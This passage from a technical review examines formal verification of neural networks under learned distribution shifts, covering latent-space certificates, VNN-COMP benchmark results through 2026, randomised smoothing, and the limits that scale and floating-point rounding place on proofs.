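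Verification was harder on ImageNet, where the verified error averaged over 100 classes rose from 0.20 at ε = 0.005 to 0.89 at ε = 0.02. The paper's introduction reports a "verified accuracy of 88%" on this dataset, but the results section gives 0.88 as the verified *error*, which fits the other ImageNet results and means a verified accuracy of 12%.

At that error, the method tolerated image changes 20% larger on average (25% according to the introduction) than a classifier trained with the same algorithm on pixel-wise balls. The advantage looks far greater in latent units, where the method tolerated changes of 20% of the latent point's typical size, compared with 0.21% for the other classifier. Because the two methods certify different sets of images, neither ratio measures how much more robust one classifier is.

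AuditAI certifies a changed system, the encoder followed by the specially trained classifier. The certificate covers the images that the encoder maps into the latent set. These may differ from the images that the generator produces from the set, because a generated image needn't encode back to the latent point it came from. If a new photograph's latent point falls inside a verified set, the system is guaranteed to give it the certified label, however poor the generator is. But nobody has proved that a face's latent point stays in the set when the face turns.

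Bharadhwaj and colleagues suggest that users check each new image against a published range for the relevant latent coordinate. They compute this range by averaging the verified ranges of the training images and widening the result by a standard deviation. Passing this check doesn't certify the new image, because each proof fixed the other coordinates at one training image's values, and the new image will have different ones. Running the verifier on the new image's own latent point would be safer, and it takes little computation with such a small classifier.

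"Bounding a Generator and a Classifier as One Network" also tests certified tower images by changing the brightness of the pixels directly. CROWN-IBP couldn't prove 96 of 1,000 certified images safe at ε = 0.5, and 85 at ε = 1.5. The paper counts these images as open to attack, but the true numbers may be lower because an image can be safe even when CROWN-IBP can't prove it.

### An invertible encoding head

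Hanspal and Lomuscio, in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks Against LVM Based Specifications*, build the latent space from a classifier's internal features. They divide the classifier into early layers F, which turn an image into features, and a task head H, which turns the features into class scores. After F they add an encoding head E, an invertible network that maps the features to a latent point. They also add a decoder that reconstructs the image from that point, but use it only to train the latent space and display counterexamples.

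The verifier runs the encoding head backwards. It takes a set of latent points z and bounds

H(E⁻¹(z)),

so neither the decoder nor the early layers are part of the problem. For any image x whose latent point is z = E(F(x)), the inverse recovers F(x) exactly, and the scores are those of the full classifier.

Take two features with

z_1 = h_1 + h_2 and z_2 = h_1 − h_2.

The inverse is h_1 = (z_1 + z_2)/2 and h_2 = (z_1 − z_2)/2. If the task head's margin is h_1 − 0.5h_2, it equals 0.25z_1 + 0.75z_2. Over the box where z_1 lies between 4 and 6 and z_2 between −1 and 1, its minimum is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. This is positive, so every image whose features map into that box gets the correct label.

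If E weren't invertible, several sets of features could map to the same latent point, and the proof might cover only one of them. Invertibility also means the latent space has as many dimensions as the features. Hanspal and Lomuscio found that a single-layer encoding head usually gave good reconstructions. They checked the singular values of its weight matrix, because a nearly singular matrix can't be inverted accurately.

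They compared this method with the usual one, in which a decoder feeds the whole classifier. One test used a classifier with 72,000 ReLUs that labelled the gender of faces in 128 × 128 photographs. Each of the 100 problems was to prove that the label stays the same along a straight path between the latent points of two images that differ by a head flip.

| Method | Activations to bound | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided | Mean time per proof (s) |
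|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small decoder | 86,000 | 59 | 41 | 0 | 32.8 |
| Deeper decoder | 100,000 | 66 | 22 | 12 | 35.3 |
| ResNet-18 decoder | 475,000 | 0 | 21 | 79 | – |
| Encoding head, late split | 64 | 95 | 5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Encoding head, earlier split | 648 | 96 | 4 | 0 | 1.9 |

Proofs with the encoding head were 17 to 88 times as fast. The method also proved 96 of 100 traffic-sign problems on ResNet-18, a much deeper classifier, in about two seconds each.

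The difference in speed is convincing, but the proof counts aren't directly comparable because the methods check different latent paths. A decoder can make the classifier look fragile by generating poor images, or robust by leaving out some variation. The encoding head avoids the second error because, if F gives two poses the same features, the classifier really does give them the same label.

The results are much weaker for latent boxes. When Hanspal and Lomuscio let every latent coordinate vary at once, the largest radius they could verify was 0.01, and they could verify it for fewer than 10% of the problems, even though their latent spaces had only 32 dimensions. They had more success varying one coordinate at a time. For many images, a coordinate trained to represent a known change, such as rotation, was safe over almost its whole range.

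This limits how far the fast proofs apply to real photographs, because the latent point of a half-turned head will almost never lie exactly on a straight path. (Taken literally, the paper's formula gives each coordinate its own mixing weight, which would make the set a box, but the text consistently describes a path.) Hanspal and Lomuscio measured the distance from the path to the latent points of intermediate poses and found it was small for most problems. This is evidence that the path is relevant, but the proof doesn't cover points off the path.

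Similarly, only 34% of the latent counterexamples on the face data still fooled the classifier after the decoder turned them into images. A short search around each one always found a real failure.

If the designer freezes the original classifier and trains only the encoding head and decoder, the certificate applies to that classifier. But Hanspal and Lomuscio warn that learning a good latent space may require training the classifier as part of the new system. Features from late layers may have lost the information needed to reconstruct the image, and splitting the classifier at an earlier layer leaves more layers to verify.

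### Certificates without a generator

Vision-language models such as CLIP offer a way to describe image changes without training a generator for them. They map images and text into one space, so a photograph of a dog lands near the words "a photo of a dog". *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024) splits a classifier into an encoder and a head, as Hanspal and Lomuscio do, and verifies only the head. It uses a vision-language model to express concepts as conditions on the encoder's output, and its proofs are sound only if those conditions capture the concepts correctly.

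Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, certify the vision-language model itself. The model represents an image as a vector z of length 1 and each class c as a text vector u_c of length 1, and it picks the class with the largest inner product. Two prompts, such as "a photo of gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza", define a plane. The method rotates the part of z that lies in this plane by an angle φ and leaves the rest alone. The margin between any two classes is then

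A cos φ + B sin φ + C,

where A, B and C are known numbers. Solving for the angles where this is zero gives the exact points at which the label can change, with no relaxation or splitting. In one example, a picture of gyoza keeps its label for the first 77% of the way towards "triangular" and then becomes a samosa.

The certificate applies to the original model, but it covers moved vectors rather than images, and perhaps no photograph of triangular gyoza produces those vectors. To test this, Yang and colleagues measured the share of the path on which the label stayed the same and compared it with the share for sequences of real photographs. The two shares differed by an average of 11.3 percentage points for cars changing colour and 26.8 for aircraft seen from different viewpoints. The photographs aren't a fully independent reference, since the vision-language model was used to order them.

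They can also allow for a mismatch of up to η between image and text vectors. The label is then safe if its margin over each rival class c′ exceeds η‖u_c − u_c′‖. But the margin can't exceed ‖u_c − u_c′‖, so the method can't certify any label once η reaches 1, which is the distance between two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.5. Yang and colleagues tested a range of values for η but didn't estimate the real mismatch, and they say that doing so would need additional annotation.

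## What has been certified against learned distribution shifts?

The main evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, who trained ordinary generators and classifiers, joined them, and counted the images they could certify. They tested six shifts on MNIST digits and four on CIFAR-10 photographs, then compared four ways of training a classifier against one of the shifts.

### Making the shifts

The method needs only pairs of clean and perturbed images, but in these experiments the perturbed images came from formulas. Wu and colleagues adapted code that Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote to test classifiers on corrupted images. The code perturbed each image with a strength drawn at random from a set range. A separate autoencoder then learned each shift from the 60,000 training digits or 50,000 training photographs.

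The fog on the CIFAR-10 photographs is computer-generated, and no camera recorded the same scene with and without it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that real pairs, such as photographs of one street at different times of day, may be costly to collect, but they think safety-critical uses could justify the cost. Their results show that a verifier can handle a learned set of images, but they are weaker evidence about real weather.

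### Certified images at three radii

For each shift, Wu and colleagues took the first 100 test images that the classifier labelled correctly. They tried to certify each image at latent radii δ of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, using their refinement method for up to 20 minutes per attempt. The digit generators had 400 hidden ReLUs, and the digit classifier had hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons.

| Shift | Certified at δ = 0.1 | Certified at δ = 0.2 | Certified at δ = 0.5 | Average time at δ = 0.5 (s) |
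|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 | 13.7 |
| MNIST contrast | 90 | 85 | 74 | 51.0 |
| MNIST blur | 86 | 79 | 65 | 36.5 |
| MNIST scale | 95 | 84 | 3 | 122.7 |
| MNIST shear | 76 | 4 | 0 | 135.6 |
| MNIST rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 | 177.9 |
| CIFAR-10 blur | 100 | 99 | 94 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-10 brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 | 18.5 |
| CIFAR-10 contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 | 40.0 |
| CIFAR-10 fog | 84 | 64 | 11 | 256.0 |

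On digit images, the verifier still certified most images at a radius of δ = 0.5 for changes of brightness, contrast and blur, which leave the strokes where they are. It certified almost none at that radius for scaling, shearing and rotation, which move the strokes. This pattern is plausible, but the results aren't directly comparable, because each generator has its own scale for δ. Doubling the radius from 0.1 to 0.2 removed nearly all the certificates for shear but only three for brightness.

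If a single latent number controlled rotation in proportion to the angle, a radius of 0.1 would allow a turn of roughly 3.5 degrees either way, and a radius of 0.5 about 17 degrees. This rough estimate uses the standard deviation of the training angles, which was about 35 degrees because they were spread evenly between −60 and 60 degrees. A real generator may spread rotation over several latent numbers, so the true angles could be quite different.

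The sets are also small compared with everything the generator can produce. Under the normal prior, one latent number falls within 0.5 standard deviations of its mean 38% of the time, but all eight do so together only about once in 2,000 draws. If most of the eight barely affect the image, the effective share covered is closer to 38%. If all eight affect it substantially, even the widest certificates cover only a small central part of the learned shift.

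The counts leave out every image that the classifier got wrong to begin with. This matters most for CIFAR-10, where the classifier has only two convolutional layers of three filters each and a hidden layer of 25 neurons. Wu and colleagues don't report its accuracy, so the 84 certificates for fog can't be converted into a share of all test photographs.

### What a missing certificate means

An image may lack a certificate because the classifier mislabels part of the set or because the verifier ran out of time, so the number of certified images is a lower bound on the number of robust ones. With shear at δ = 0.2, at least 4 of the 100 digits are robust, and the true number could be much higher.

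Wu and colleagues don't report how many of the other 96 had counterexamples, but the running times give some indication. At δ = 0.5 the verifier certified no sheared digits, yet the average time was 135.6 seconds, so the average must include attempts that didn't end in a proof. If it covers all 100 attempts, at most 11 ran for the full 20 minutes, and the others stopped earlier, most likely because the verifier found a real counterexample. But if the average leaves out attempts that timed out, it doesn't limit how many there were.

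A classifier that makes real mistakes needs retraining. But if certificates are missing because the verifier is timing out, a faster verifier or a longer time limit might produce them without any change to the classifier.

### Four ways to train the classifier

Wu and colleagues also tested whether training affects the certified rate, using sheared digits. They compared four methods:

- Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is standard training, which minimises the average error on the training images.
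- Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains on data from several environments and favours features that predict the label equally well in all of them.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD) training searches for small pixel changes that fool the classifier and trains it on the results.
- Model-based dataset augmentation (MDA), which belongs to a family of methods in Robey's thesis, trains the classifier on images from a learned model of the shift.

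Only MDA uses knowledge of the shift. For each classifier, Wu and colleagues tried to certify the first 500 images it labelled correctly. They also measured its accuracy on the whole test set, using both the original digits and sheared digits from the generator.

| Training | Accuracy on original digits | Accuracy on generated digits | Certified at δ = 0.05 | Certified at δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
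| ERM | 97.9% | 71.6% | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| IRM | 97.8% | 78.7% | 91.4% | 37.0% |
| PGD | 97.0% | 79.5% | 91.0% | 73.8% |
| MDA | 97.2% | 96.5% | 97.2% | 86.6% |

MDA did best at both radii and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on the original digits. But it had an advantage because it was trained and tested on generated images. Wu and colleagues don't report accuracy on digits sheared directly by the formula, which would have shown whether the benefit extends beyond the generator's images.

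IRM and PGD had almost the same accuracy on generated digits, but at δ = 0.1 PGD's certified rate was twice as high. This is possible because accuracy is an average, while a certificate requires the right label at every point in the set. For example, a classifier that mislabels a fifth of the latent points for every digit is 80% accurate but robust on none of the digits. If it instead mislabeled every latent point for a fifth of the digits, it would still be 80% accurate but would be robust on the other 80% of them.

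The IRM and PGD classifiers scored 91.4% and 91.0% at δ = 0.05, but diverged when the radius doubled. IRM beat standard training by 18 points at the smaller radius and trailed it by 25 at the larger one. Ranking training methods at a single radius can therefore be misleading.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the IRM classifier is much less robust. They may be right, since PGD training discourages scores that change sharply when the image changes slightly, and nothing in IRM's training does. But the IRM classifier could also be harder to verify, because networks that react strongly to small changes tend to have looser bounds. We can't distinguish poor robustness from loose bounds without the number of counterexamples for each method.

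The smaller differences are also somewhat uncertain. In the earlier test on 100 images, a standard classifier with the same architecture had 76% of its sheared digits certified at δ = 0.1, compared with 62.4% here. Wu and colleagues trained the classifiers for this comparison separately and tested them on more images. Either change could explain the gap of almost 14 points, but that gap is larger than PGD's lead over standard training and MDA's lead over PGD. Confirming the order of these three methods would require several classifiers per method. The drop in IRM's rate from 91.4% to 37.0% is large and concerns a single classifier, so it can't be dismissed in this way.

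### Proof and probability

Wong and Kolter's earlier certificates for learned sets came from randomised smoothing, so they hold with high probability rather than with certainty.

Applied to a latent space, smoothing turns the classifier into a vote. The program adds random noise to the latent point many times, generates an image from each noisy point and classifies it. The label with the most votes wins. Suppose the noise is normal with standard deviation s in every coordinate, and the winning label has a probability p above one half. Then the vote can't change for any latent point within a Euclidean distance of

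R = sΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

Nobody can compute p exactly, so the program estimates it from samples. If 1,000 noisy images all get the same label, then p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence. With s = 0.5, this certifies a radius of about 1.23. If 100,000 images all get the same label, the radius rises to about 1.9. The other 0.1% is the chance that the sampling was unlucky and the certificate is wrong, a risk that more samples can reduce but not remove.

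The big advantage of smoothing is that it only has to run the networks. It needs no linear relaxations, so sigmoids, transposed convolutions and great depth do not loosen the bounds, and it works on networks far too large for a verifier.

The guarantee applies to the vote over noisy images, not to the original classifier, and the two can disagree. At p = 0.993, up to 0.7% of the noisy images could get the wrong label without affecting the certificate, so the certified set might contain a small region of latent points that the original classifier gets wrong. A deterministic verifier would have to reject such a set. The deployed system also has to run the vote for every image it labels, which multiplies the computation required.

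Smoothing gives no certificate when the votes are too evenly split. It may turn up mislabelled images, but unlike a deterministic verifier, it doesn't search for them. Wu and colleagues didn't run smoothing on their own networks, so their results don't show which method certifies more images at a given radius.

### Tracing a counterexample to its cause

The main weakness of learned sets is that the guarantee is only as good as the generator. Wu and colleagues regard counterexamples as a partial remedy. A person can look at the picture generated for a counterexample and judge whether the generator or the classifier failed.

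Suppose the verifier reports that a sheared 4 gets the label 9. If the picture shows a clear, slanted 4, a developer can confirm that the classifier is at fault by shearing the original digit with the formula instead of the generator and classifying the result. For a shift without a formula, such as snow, the developer needs new photographs to confirm this.

A broken or smeared digit suggests that the fault is in the generator instead. A strongly distorted 4 may also really look like a 9, in which case both networks are working properly and the latent set is too large for the property to make sense.

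After each repair, the developer runs the verifier again. Wu and colleagues compare this cycle to industrial practice, where verification teams keep adjusting their specifications with the people building the product.

A successful proof produces no counterexample image to inspect, so a faulty generator can go unnoticed. If a generator's output did not depend on its latent numbers, it would produce the same image everywhere in the set, and every certificate would be easy to obtain. The 94 certificates for CIFAR-10 blur at δ = 0.5 could reflect a robust classifier or a generator that hardly varies the blur. People therefore need to inspect samples from the certified sets as well as the counterexamples. Wu and colleagues show sample images for fog and brightness on CIFAR-10 but not for blur.

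### Shear in the verification competition

The team behind the verifier Marabou, which includes Wu, turned the shear experiment into dist_shift, a benchmark for the yearly verification competition. It first appeared in 2023 (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023, *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*) and again in 2024 (*The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, 2024). The verifier CORA competed on it in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

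In each problem, the verifier is given a composed network and one MNIST digit and must determine whether the classifier correctly labels every image in a learned shear set. In 2026 there were 72 problems with a total time limit of six hours, or an average of five minutes each.

The network seems to be the smallest generator and classifier pair from the 2022 experiments. The competition reports list sizes from 342,000 to 855,000 parameters. The lower figure matches the generator with 200 hidden ReLUs and the classifier with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, which together have 342,690 parameters by the layer sizes that Wu and colleagues give. The upper figure matches their prior network, which has 855,756 parameters but only computes the centre and scale of the latent set. The reports also list 792 inputs, but 784 of these are the pixels of the given digit, so only the eight latent numbers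 vary.

The latent set is almost certainly a box, although it is described as a ball. Ladner and colleagues note that the file format used until 2026 couldn't express linear constraints between variables, let alone a round set.

The table compares the first year with the latest. A dash means that the verifier has no result for that year.

| Verifier | Proved, 2023 | Refuted, 2023 | Proved, 2026 | Refuted, 2026 |
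|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 67 | 5 | 64 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 66 | 5 | 64 | 8 |
| NeuralSAT | 66 | 5 | 64 | 8 |
| Marabou | 55 | 5 | – | – |
| NNV | 0 | 4 | 49 | 8 |
| CORA | – | – | 64 | 8 |
| n2v | – | – | 64 | 8 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 64 | 8 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 53 | 8 |

α,β-CROWN solved every problem in both years. The drop from 67 proofs to 64 doesn't mean that it got worse, because it also refuted three more properties. A property can't be both true and false, so at least three of the problems must have changed between the two competitions.

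Marabou solved 60 of the 72 problems on its own team's benchmark, and three other verifiers solved more. Brix and colleagues don't say whether Marabou used the refinement method from 2022. Marabou ran on CPUs, while α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT used a GPU. The hardware can't fully explain the gap, since PyRAT ran on the same kind of machine as Marabou and solved 71.

By 2026, six verifiers solved all 72 problems, so the benchmark no longer separates the best tools. Most of the problems are easy enough for SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program that Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, wrote partly to identify benchmarks that have become too easy. It searches for a counterexample, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops if neither works. It solved 61 of the problems without any branch and bound.

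The counterexamples were also easy to find. SobolBox, which treats the network as a black box and searches by sampling and optimisation, found all eight but proved none of the true properties. Even so, ACT received penalties on seven of the eight false properties, although it proved all 64 true ones. Agate received penalties on all eight, which its developer attributes to a late bug that made its counterexamples invalid.

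The benchmark's description doesn't give the value of δ, so these results can't be converted into certified radii. They show that current verifiers solve problems of this size and difficulty within minutes, but not how large the radius could get before the verifiers fail.

### Larger images

The largest photographs in Wu and colleagues' proofs were 32 × 32 pixels. They say their classifiers had to be smaller than popular architectures such as ResNet because of the limits of the solver inside their refinement loop. Hanspal and Lomuscio later verified a decoder joined to a classifier of 128 × 128 faces, but their successful proofs covered straight paths between two latent points rather than boxes.

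In 2026, sheared digits were still the only learned shift among the competition benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe, although other benchmarks used much larger images and networks.

Its closest counterpart with colour photographs is MetaRoom, which tests whether a classifier still recognises an indoor object when the camera moves slightly. The images measure 32 × 56 pixels and come from a detailed three-dimensional scan, so no generator has to learn the movement. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties and refuted six. But the movements are tiny, such as 0.01 millimetres and 0.00025 degrees. The benchmark also bounds each pixel separately, using an interval that covers every value the pixel takes during the movement, so it loses the dependence between pixels that a composed network would preserve.

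## How large a composed network can current verifiers handle?

By 2026, sheared digits were no longer hard enough to show where the best verifiers fail. The yearly competition's cGAN benchmark, named after the conditional generative adversarial network that generates its images, uses a harder composed network. The largest version has 68 million parameters, about 200 times as many as the shear network. But results on other networks suggest that the number of parameters isn't the most important measure of size.

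### Reading a distance back from an image

Feiyang Cai, Ali ArjomandBigdeli and Stanley Bak proposed the cGAN benchmark, which Brix and colleagues describe. The generator produces an image of the view from a car with another vehicle ahead of it. Its five inputs are the distance to that vehicle and four noise values that control the rest of the scene. A second network, the discriminator, takes the image and returns a score for how real it looks and an estimate of the distance. The images measure 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 pixels. Some of the networks are convolutional, and others use a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and computes how much each patch should influence the others.

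This is a regression problem, since the output to check is a number and not a label. Each problem lets the input distance vary between c − r and c + r, and gives the noise values small intervals of their own. The estimate g must then stay within a slightly wider interval, from c − R to c + R. A verifier therefore has to show that two quantities are never negative:

c + R − g and g − (c − R).

It can bound them in the same way as the margins of a classifier.

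Even perfect networks would leave little room for loose bounds. Suppose r is 0.10 and R is 0.12. If the estimate always equalled the input distance, both quantities would have a minimum of 0.02. If the discriminator overestimated every distance by 0.015, the first minimum would fall to 0.005, and a verifier whose bound was off by more than 0.005 couldn't prove the property. If it overestimated them by more than 0.02, the property would be false.

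A proof shows that the two networks are consistent with each other on distance, but both could be wrong in the same way because they were trained together. The property also leaves out the realism score, so it can hold for images that no camera would record.

### Proofs and counterexamples in 2026

The 2026 benchmark had 21 problems on eight networks and a total time limit of six hours, or about 17 minutes per problem. Ladner and colleagues give these results:

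| Tool | Reported as proved | Refuted | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 8 | 11 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 12 | 0 |
| NNV | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| CORA | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 9 | 10 | 2 |

Agate also entered but solved nothing and received 18 penalties.

α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved 20 of the 21 problems, or 95.2%. Vibecheck was new in 2026 and came second overall. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. Bak had also helped to propose the benchmark, so the team knew these networks well.

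SobolBox reports a property as true if the most extreme outputs it has found stay within the permitted range. The real extremes may lie further out, so its nine "proved" answers are not proofs, and Ladner and colleagues call them unsound. All nine happened to be right. SobolBox's two wrong answers were on false properties, most likely because its search missed the counterexamples.

Of the 21 properties, 12 are false and nine are true. The hardest seems to be a true one that only two tools settled. SobolBox must be one of the two, since it reported all nine true properties as proved. Only one sound verifier therefore proved this property, so at least two of α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT failed on it. Still, for every property, at least one sound tool gave the correct answer. If the benchmark's listed sizes are current, this includes the network with 68 million parameters, though the totals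 don't show whether any tool proved a property of that network or only refuted one.

NNV, CORA and n2v each found between 6 and 11 counterexamples but no proofs. Proving a property requires tight bounds all the way through the network, but refuting it takes only one counterexample, and a network with five inputs can be searched well for one even if the network is large.

For 11 of the 12 false properties, the fastest tool found a counterexample in under a second, while the fastest proofs of the true properties took between about three seconds and more than a minute. A tool that could only search for counterexamples might have solved 12 of the 21 problems, so the share of problems solved is a poor measure of a tool's ability to prove true properties.

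It is harder to say how much verifiers have improved on this benchmark. It has been part of the competition since 2023, when Brix and colleagues listed the same five inputs and range of network sizes. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* repeats that description. But the 2026 problems have a new name, cgan2026, which suggests that the set changed, so a higher score than in earlier years could come from easier problems.

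The tools and their hardware changed too. Kaulen and colleagues list seven tools for 2025, compared with 13 in 2026, and PyRAT moved from a CPU-only machine to one with a GPU. Ladner and colleagues suggest that future competitions include benchmarks for tracking progress from year to year.

### A smaller network with four inputs

Most verifiers can handle a composed network if it is small enough. The LinearizeNN benchmark uses the runway generator and controller of Katz and colleagues, which together have 203,000 parameters and four inputs.

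ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues had approximated this controller with a set of linear formulas, one for each region of the input space. The benchmark checks whether the approximation is close enough. For every input x in a region, the steering command Y must satisfy

Ax + b + U_lb ≤ Y ≤ Ax + b + U_ub,

where Ax + b is the command from the formula, and U_lb and U_ub are the lowest and highest errors allowed.

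This property compares the network's output with its input, which the competition's original file format couldn't express. ArjomandBigdeli and Bak therefore added a connection that carries the input past the network and a linear layer that combines it with the output.

The extra connection also lets a backward pass cancel the terms that the network and the formula share, as it did for the pixels of the two-pixel generator.

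Fifty-nine of the 60 properties are true. Eight verifiers solved all 60, including NNV, CORA and nnenum, which had proved no properties of the cGAN networks, while n2v failed to solve six.

However, SuperSimple, which has no branch and bound, solved only 15 of the runway problems, although it had solved most of the sheared digits. The runway network is smaller than the shear network, but a single round of bounds wasn't tight enough to verify most of its properties. The network has only four inputs, so splitting the box into smaller ones is a practical way to tighten the bounds.

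### Hundreds of inputs

The radio decoders that Le and colleagues studied in October 2026 have few parameters but many inputs. The largest has 143,400 parameters, about a five-hundredth as many as the largest cGAN network, but it receives 256 radio symbols of two numbers each, and random noise can change all 512 numbers independently.

No classifier follows the decoder. The property concerns the rebuilt image itself, whose average absolute pixel error must stay below a limit. For an original pixel value x and a rebuilt value x̂, the error is

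|x − x̂| = ReLU(x − x̂) + ReLU(x̂ − x).

The verifier can therefore treat the error as two more ReLUs per pixel. This field usually measures quality with squared errors, which would need a different relaxation.

The decoders also use an activation called PReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a learned number a instead of replacing them with zero. For an unstable input between l and u, the upper line again joins the two ends of the graph, and the lower line can have any slope from a to 1. At zero, the upper line is too high by

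−ul(1 − a)/(u − l).

For a = 0.25 and inputs from −1 to 1, this gives an error of 0.375, compared with 0.5 for a ReLU. The PReLU is easier to bound because its bend is less sharp. Replacing it with a ReLU would have raised the average pixel error by 23% to 29%, and Le and colleagues point out that any proof would then have applied to a different, worse model.

After retraining, the largest decoder reached a bound of 0.08, but only at a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 decibels, which is much cleaner than the 1 to 13 decibels in the training data. At 10 decibels the bound was 0.85, which guarantees very little on a scale where 1 is the difference between black and white.

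The size of the noise box explains much of this. At a ratio of γ decibels, the noise on each number has a standard deviation of

√(1/(2 × 10^(γ/10))).

The paper's example box, which extends three standard deviations in each direction, reaches 0.067 at 30 decibels and 0.67 at 10 decibels. The transmitted numbers typically have a magnitude of about 0.71, so at 10 decibels the verifier has to allow for noise almost as large as the signal on all 512 numbers at once.

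Even a box of this size, which covers noise up to three standard deviations, contains the noise on all 512 numbers in only about a quarter of transmissions, although it contains the noise on any one number 99.7% of the time. For the smallest decoder, with 64 numbers, the share is about 84%. The remaining transmissions may still have small errors, but the certificate doesn't cover them.

The retraining reduced an upper limit on how much the decoder can magnify a change in its input, from 215.6 to 25.5, but it also lowered image quality by 2.01 decibels, which means the mean squared error rose by about 59%.

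Computing a bound took about a tenth of a second on a single consumer graphics card. Le and colleagues suggest that a receiver could therefore re-verify itself whenever radio conditions change. But each certificate is for a known image and its transmitted symbols, and the receiver has neither. The sender could compute the certificate instead, or a developer could compute certificates for a set of test images in advance.

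The cGAN networks and the radio decoders differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but together they show that parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. So does VGGNet16, an ordinary photograph classifier with 138 million parameters, the most of any network in the competition. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties in 2026, including some that let a single pixel vary and others that let all 150,528 input values vary. Difficulty depends mostly on how much the permitted inputs can change the activations inside the network. This fits the results for VSCAN, whose proofs nearly disappeared as its latent space grew from 16 to 64 numbers.

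### The gap to current image generators

Generators in everyday use are far larger than any of these. FLUX.1, an image generator that Black Forest Labs released in 2024, has 12 billion parameters, about 176 times as many as the largest cGAN network. It can generate images of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, 256 times as many pixels as in the largest cGAN images.

Such generators also run the same network several times to turn random noise into a picture. A verifier would have to treat each run as another copy of the network, as in the braking study, where α,β-CROWN became too slow beyond three control steps. For an image of this size, FLUX.1 starts from more than 260,000 random numbers, compared with four for the cGAN generator.

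A researcher could fix most of the noise and vary it along only a few directions, so that the input set has as few dimensions as the latent boxes discussed so far. But this wouldn't reduce the number of neurons. If a layer had 10 million values, a dense matrix of coefficients linking it to another layer of the same size would have 10¹⁴ entries and take up 400 terabytes. The graphics cards in the competition had at most 24 gigabytes of memory. Convolutions need far fewer coefficients, but the attention layers in transformers can connect every part of an image to every other part.

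Attention is also harder to relax than a ReLU, because it multiplies values that all depend on the input. The competition's ViT benchmark tests two transformer classifiers, with at most 76,000 parameters and three layers, on CIFAR-10 images in which each value can change by up to 1/255. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties within the limit of 100 seconds each. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark and removed the properties that a simple method could prove, so the result makes transformers look harder to verify than they are on average. But the networks are tiny, and the permitted changes are too small to see.

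The cGAN benchmark includes transformers with five inputs that vary over small ranges. Its published totals count transformers and convolutional networks together, so it is unclear from those totals how many of the eight proofs involved a transformer.

For now, the practical way to use a very large generator is to leave it out of the proof, as Bharadhwaj and colleagues did by attaching a small classifier to the latent space. The certificate then covers a different system and is less closely tied to the generated images.

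### When the deployed network rounds

A proof that assumes exact real arithmetic can fail for the network as it runs on a computer, because computers round. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and computes 1,000 + 4 − 1,000. If it adds first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000 and gets 0. If it subtracts first, it gets 4. Real computers keep many more digits, but their results also depend on the order of operations, which can change with the hardware, the software, and even the number of images the network processes at once.

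*No Soundness in the Real World* tested verifiers on networks deliberately built to behave differently depending on the order of operations, precision and rounding rules used to run them. None of the verifiers was sound in practice, including those, such as DeepZ, that account for their own rounding. Their bounds contain the result of exact arithmetic, but not necessarily every result that a deployed network could produce. Running the verifier at higher precision doesn't help, because the deployed network still rounds. The bounds are reliable if the verifier matches the deployed network in all three, which requires a deployment where they never change.

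In an ordinary trained network, rounding errors are usually tiny compared with the margin, so the main risk is to existing certificates where the margin is almost zero. The risk is greater when the network comes from someone who might want to hide its behaviour.

Composed networks create another rounding problem for certificates, because the generator produces unrounded pixel values while a camera usually stores each value as one of 256 levels. Rounding to the nearest level moves a pixel by up to 1/510, or about 0.002. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has a coefficient of 0.05 or −0.05 in the margin, rounding could change the margin by as much as 0.3. A verifier can allow for this by letting every generated pixel vary by another 1/510, but this loosens the bound.

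Rounding also affects how the competition judges answers. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated a problem's constraints by a small tolerance. For example, if a latent box ended at z = 1, a point slightly beyond 1 could count as a counterexample. One tool could then correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it.

In 2026 the organisers tightened the check. Ladner and colleagues explain that a counterexample must now lie exactly within the permitted inputs, and the organisers run the network on it themselves. If the output misses a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still earns full points, but its answer can't be used to penalise a tool that reported a proof.

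False proofs are harder to catch than false counterexamples. The organisers accept a reported proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the ViT benchmark, ACT reported all 200 properties as proved, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, and received full marks. ACT may be much better at bounding transformers, or some of its answers may be wrong. We can't tell which from this benchmark, because its designers had removed the problems for which they could find counterexamples.

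SoundnessBench, a separate set of problems, tests for this kind of error by hiding counterexamples where standard searches are unlikely to find them. On its 60 problems, α,β-CROWN received one penalty, NeuralSAT eight, and Vibecheck none. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want the competition to require a written proof for every property that a tool reports as true.
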